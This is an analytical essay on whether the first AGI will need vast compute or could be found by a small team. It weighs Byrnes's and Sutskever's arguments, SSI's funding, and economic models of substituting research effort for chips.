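Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects AGI to come from an algorithm of that kind. By AGI he means AI that could, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. He thinks large language models will never be able to do this, however much their developers spend.

Byrnes infers from the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet worked out. In his account, the cortex consists of about 100 million similar units that all run more or less the same learning algorithm, and the instructions for building it fit in a fairly small genome. The same design, unmodified, enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

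He guesses that a system built on it could be trained from scratch on a single gaming GPU. Once early versions did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of further work. He thinks tens of thousands of people and organisations around the world could then build one, so inspecting large data centres would be of little use.

Byrnes's compute estimate, a thousandth of what went into language models in 2022, is at the optimistic end. PaLM, a Google model from that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a thousandth of that would cost about $3,500 on rented H100s. Spread over 32 years, it comes to 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP per second, which is below Carlsmith's main range. The estimate could still be right if an AI needs much less than 32 years' worth of experience. Byrnes offers it as a guess and does not defend it in the essay.

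The cortex is good evidence that an efficient learning algorithm exists, but it gives little reason to think a small team will find it. An algorithm can be short and still very hard to discover. Byrnes himself notes that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars without learning how the cortex works. He compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when he wrote, because its proof might be elegant and still take a very long time to find.

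Byrnes expected language models to help find the new algorithm only in the way that search engines and software libraries help researchers now. A proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which suggests that they may contribute much more. Mathematics is a favourable case, because a computer can check a proof, while a new learning algorithm has to be tested in experiments. But if large models helped to find a cheap algorithm, its discovery would still depend partly on the clusters that trained them.

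Ilya Sutskever makes a more moderate claim. He co-created AlexNet, was later OpenAI's chief scientist and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had returned to an "age of research", after five years in which companies mostly scaled up the same recipe. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

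Sutskever thinks the main problem is that models generalise much worse than people. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain some of that, since our ancestors needed good eyesight and coordination for millions of years. But it can't explain why people also learn mathematics and programming from so few examples, because those skills are too recent. Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning, which a machine could in principle share. He adds that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could be an obstacle. If so, Carlsmith's central estimate is too low.

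Sutskever argues that testing a new idea does not require the largest cluster. AlexNet used two GPUs. The experiments behind the transformer used at most 64 GPUs from 2017, which he compares to about two of today's. At $2 an hour each, two modern GPUs cost less than $3,000 a month. He agrees that more computation helps in building the very best system, especially when every company uses the same approach, and he does not say that AGI itself would be cheap.

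AlexNet and the transformer are also successes chosen in hindsight, so their GPU counts leave out the GPUs used on ideas that looked just as promising and failed. Patel pointed out that researchers adopted the transformer as larger and larger experiments confirmed its value, and asked how SSI, with 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer. This is a real difficulty because the transformer's advantage over older designs grew with scale, so a small test would have understated it.

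### The cost of searching

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation win in the end, "and by a large margin". This seems to favour whoever has the most chips. Researchers kept building human knowledge into their programs because it helped with the computers they had. Then computation got cheaper, and simpler methods that could exploit it overtook those programs.

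Sutton's lesson is weaker evidence that AGI needs a giant cluster than people who cite it tend to assume. A learning algorithm like the cortex's would also be a general method that improves with more computation. Sutton's explanation depends on computation getting cheaper, which is as much a reason to expect AGI to become affordable as to expect the first AGI to be huge. The lesson does suggest that a large company will build a better system than a small team with the same algorithm, but it doesn't imply a minimum price for AGI.

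The search for the algorithm is a better reason to expect a high cost. In its simplest form:

search cost = number of designs tried × cost of testing each one

Suppose the right design is one of 1,000 plausible candidates and a full test of each costs $1.4 million. On average, researchers would spend about $700 million to find it. If smaller tests costing a thousandth as much could identify the right design, the search would cost about $700,000. The reliability of small tests therefore matters more in this example than the cost of the final run, but nobody can know how reliable they would be for an algorithm that hasn't been discovered.

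The first version that works will probably also be inefficient. If it needed 1,000 times as much computation as the brain, a full training run would cost $1.4 billion, so only a rich developer could find out that it worked. Natural selection builds complex organs through many small steps, each useful in itself, which is some evidence that partial versions of the brain's algorithm would be partly useful. A company with a large cluster could exploit them first.

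Byrnes thinks a brain-like system would do nothing impressive until it was almost finished, so there would be no long period in which a larger cluster gave anyone a lead. That could happen if the pieces work only in combination. But researchers would then have to get nearly everything right before seeing much benefit, which would make the search for such a system harder.

### What small laboratories have raised and shown

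SSI is the best-funded attempt to test this kind of approach. Sutskever and two colleagues founded it in June 2024 to build safe superintelligence, and at first planned to release nothing before then. It raised $1 billion that September, when it had ten employees, and $2 billion more the following spring.

Its funding since then is less clear. Sutskever said in November 2025 that SSI had raised $3 billion. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites the data company PitchBook for a total of $7 billion before Nvidia invested in July 2026. Neither company disclosed how much Nvidia invested, but press reports put it at $5 billion. SSI has raised between $7 billion and $12 billion, depending on which figures are right and whether they overlap. Only 33 people listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn at the time.

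SSI had no revenue, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in late August that the company had not yet unveiled a product. Its research is secret, but Nvidia looked at some of it before investing, which suggests that the research contains something of interest. However, Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest, because SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's TPUs.

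The deal shows that a laboratory devoted to new ideas wants much more computing power once it thinks it has found one. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) quotes Sutskever as saying that SSI now has research worth scaling up, and that a large Nvidia computer will make this possible. At Colossus 2's cost of about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, the whole $5 billion would buy around 156,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the first phase of Colossus 1 but less than a tenth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

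This fits what Sutskever told Patel, that a modest amount of computation can prove an idea, though more helps to build the best system. He argued that SSI's $3 billion buys more research than it seems to, because the company has no customers to serve and no sales staff to pay. Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. SSI could afford hundreds of $1.4 million runs, so if such runs are enough for AGI, its problem is finding the right one. It may want the larger computer simply to move faster, so the Nvidia deal does not show that cheap runs can't reach AGI.

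Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, made a similar deal with Nvidia in March 2026 and released its first model in July, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026). But its Inkling model is a language model trained in much the usual way, so it provides little evidence about new approaches.

Two companies are limited evidence, and both have famous founders who can raise billions. A five-person team with a better algorithm might go unnoticed until it published. But no small laboratory has yet publicly shown a new approach that rivals large language models, and SSI's plans suggest that a promising idea increases demand for chips.

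### Whether research effort can replace chips

A team with few chips could try to make up for them by thinking harder, designing better experiments and discarding bad ideas before testing them. Economists describe how well this works with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the standard formula:

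output = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is research effort and γ is the weight on compute. Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and effort rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed:

With σ = 0.5: 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.98

With σ = 2: (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)² ≈ 30

The table gives research output, relative to the start, for several elasticities.

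| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the effort | 100 times the effort | Unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between chips and research effort is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits progress no matter how much research is done, but if it is above 1, enough research can make up for almost any shortage of chips.

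The question becomes more pressing when AI does the research, because better algorithms then produce more research effort, which produces better algorithms. Whitfill and Wu describe the improvement of algorithms as:

growth of A = θ × A^φ × output^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ sets the pace of progress. φ captures whether discoveries get easier or harder as algorithms improve, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If σ is above 1, progress can accelerate explosively on a fixed number of chips as long as φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, φ alone must be greater than 1, but then human researchers could have set off the same explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

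One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computation can replace researchers, is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Companies would behave this way if chips could easily replace people, and the resulting estimate of σ is 2.58.

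Their alternative version counts how many experiments a company can run near the size of its best models, instead of raw computation. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies kept paying for experiments, as they would if researchers were of little use without them. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more experiments.

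Neither estimate deserves much trust, because the study has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 give a very different ratio, with about nine times as much R&D compute going to other work as to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but changes in it over the decade could distort both results.

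The version based on experiments seems more accurate for improving today's large models, because some gains appear only at large scale. But if a full-sized experiment took only one gaming GPU, as it might with the kind of algorithm Byrnes imagines, a small company could run thousands of experiments and the chip shortage would hardly matter. The elasticity measured for language models therefore doesn't show whether a different approach would be cheap to develop.

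Work from 2026 examines research done by AI more closely, though mostly through theory. Tadepalli treats research as a set of tasks that complement each other, some of which only people can do. In his model, better AI gets more work out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that require people. Until that share is very small, the human tasks hold back the rest. The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so it cannot show whether a shortage of them would stop the process.

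*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the possible bottlenecks into human labour, data, and chips for experiments, training and running AI researchers. A small team can rent AI researchers by the hour, and they may replace much of its staff. Experiments and training get cheaper only if the team finds a method that needs less of both.

There is some practical evidence that AI can save compute. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose improvements cut a language model's training time by 1%. That would save about $20 million on a $2 billion run. The saving is small, and Google had plenty of chips available when it found it. AI systems that do research also need chips to run, and they already use a noticeable share of Anthropic's R&D compute. Increasing this work a hundredfold would itself require a large cluster, unless the AI came to need much less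 compute to run.

### The first AGI and later copies

An AGI as efficient as Carlsmith's central estimate would be very cheap to run. At 40% of peak speed, one copy would need 2.5 H100s:

2.5 × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $44,000 a year

That is about an eighth of a junior research scientist's pay at OpenAI or Anthropic, and the copy would work around the clock. If the model had as many parameters as the brain has synapses, the price would be this low only if many copies shared the same stored parameters, because storing them would take more than a thousand chips even for a single copy. A company serving thousands of copies at once would therefore pay much less per copy than a hobbyist running one.

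Later developers could also train their own version for less. At the middle rate used earlier, costs fall 4.2-fold a year, so a run that costs $10 billion today would cost $1.4 million in about six years. Copies of the first AGI might shorten that time by working on better algorithms. If σ is 2, a hundredfold increase in research effort would make that work about thirty times faster. If σ is 0.5, the same increase would at most double the speed, and later developers would have to wait for more chips.

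For the first AGI to be cheap, a small team would have to find the right algorithm and recognise it in small experiments before anyone with a large cluster got a rougher version to work. That is possible, but the known successes of low-budget projects so far, from AlexNet to the transformer, were all steps that others then scaled up. Byrnes's gaming GPU is more plausible as the hardware for training a late copy, once the developer already knows which algorithm to use.
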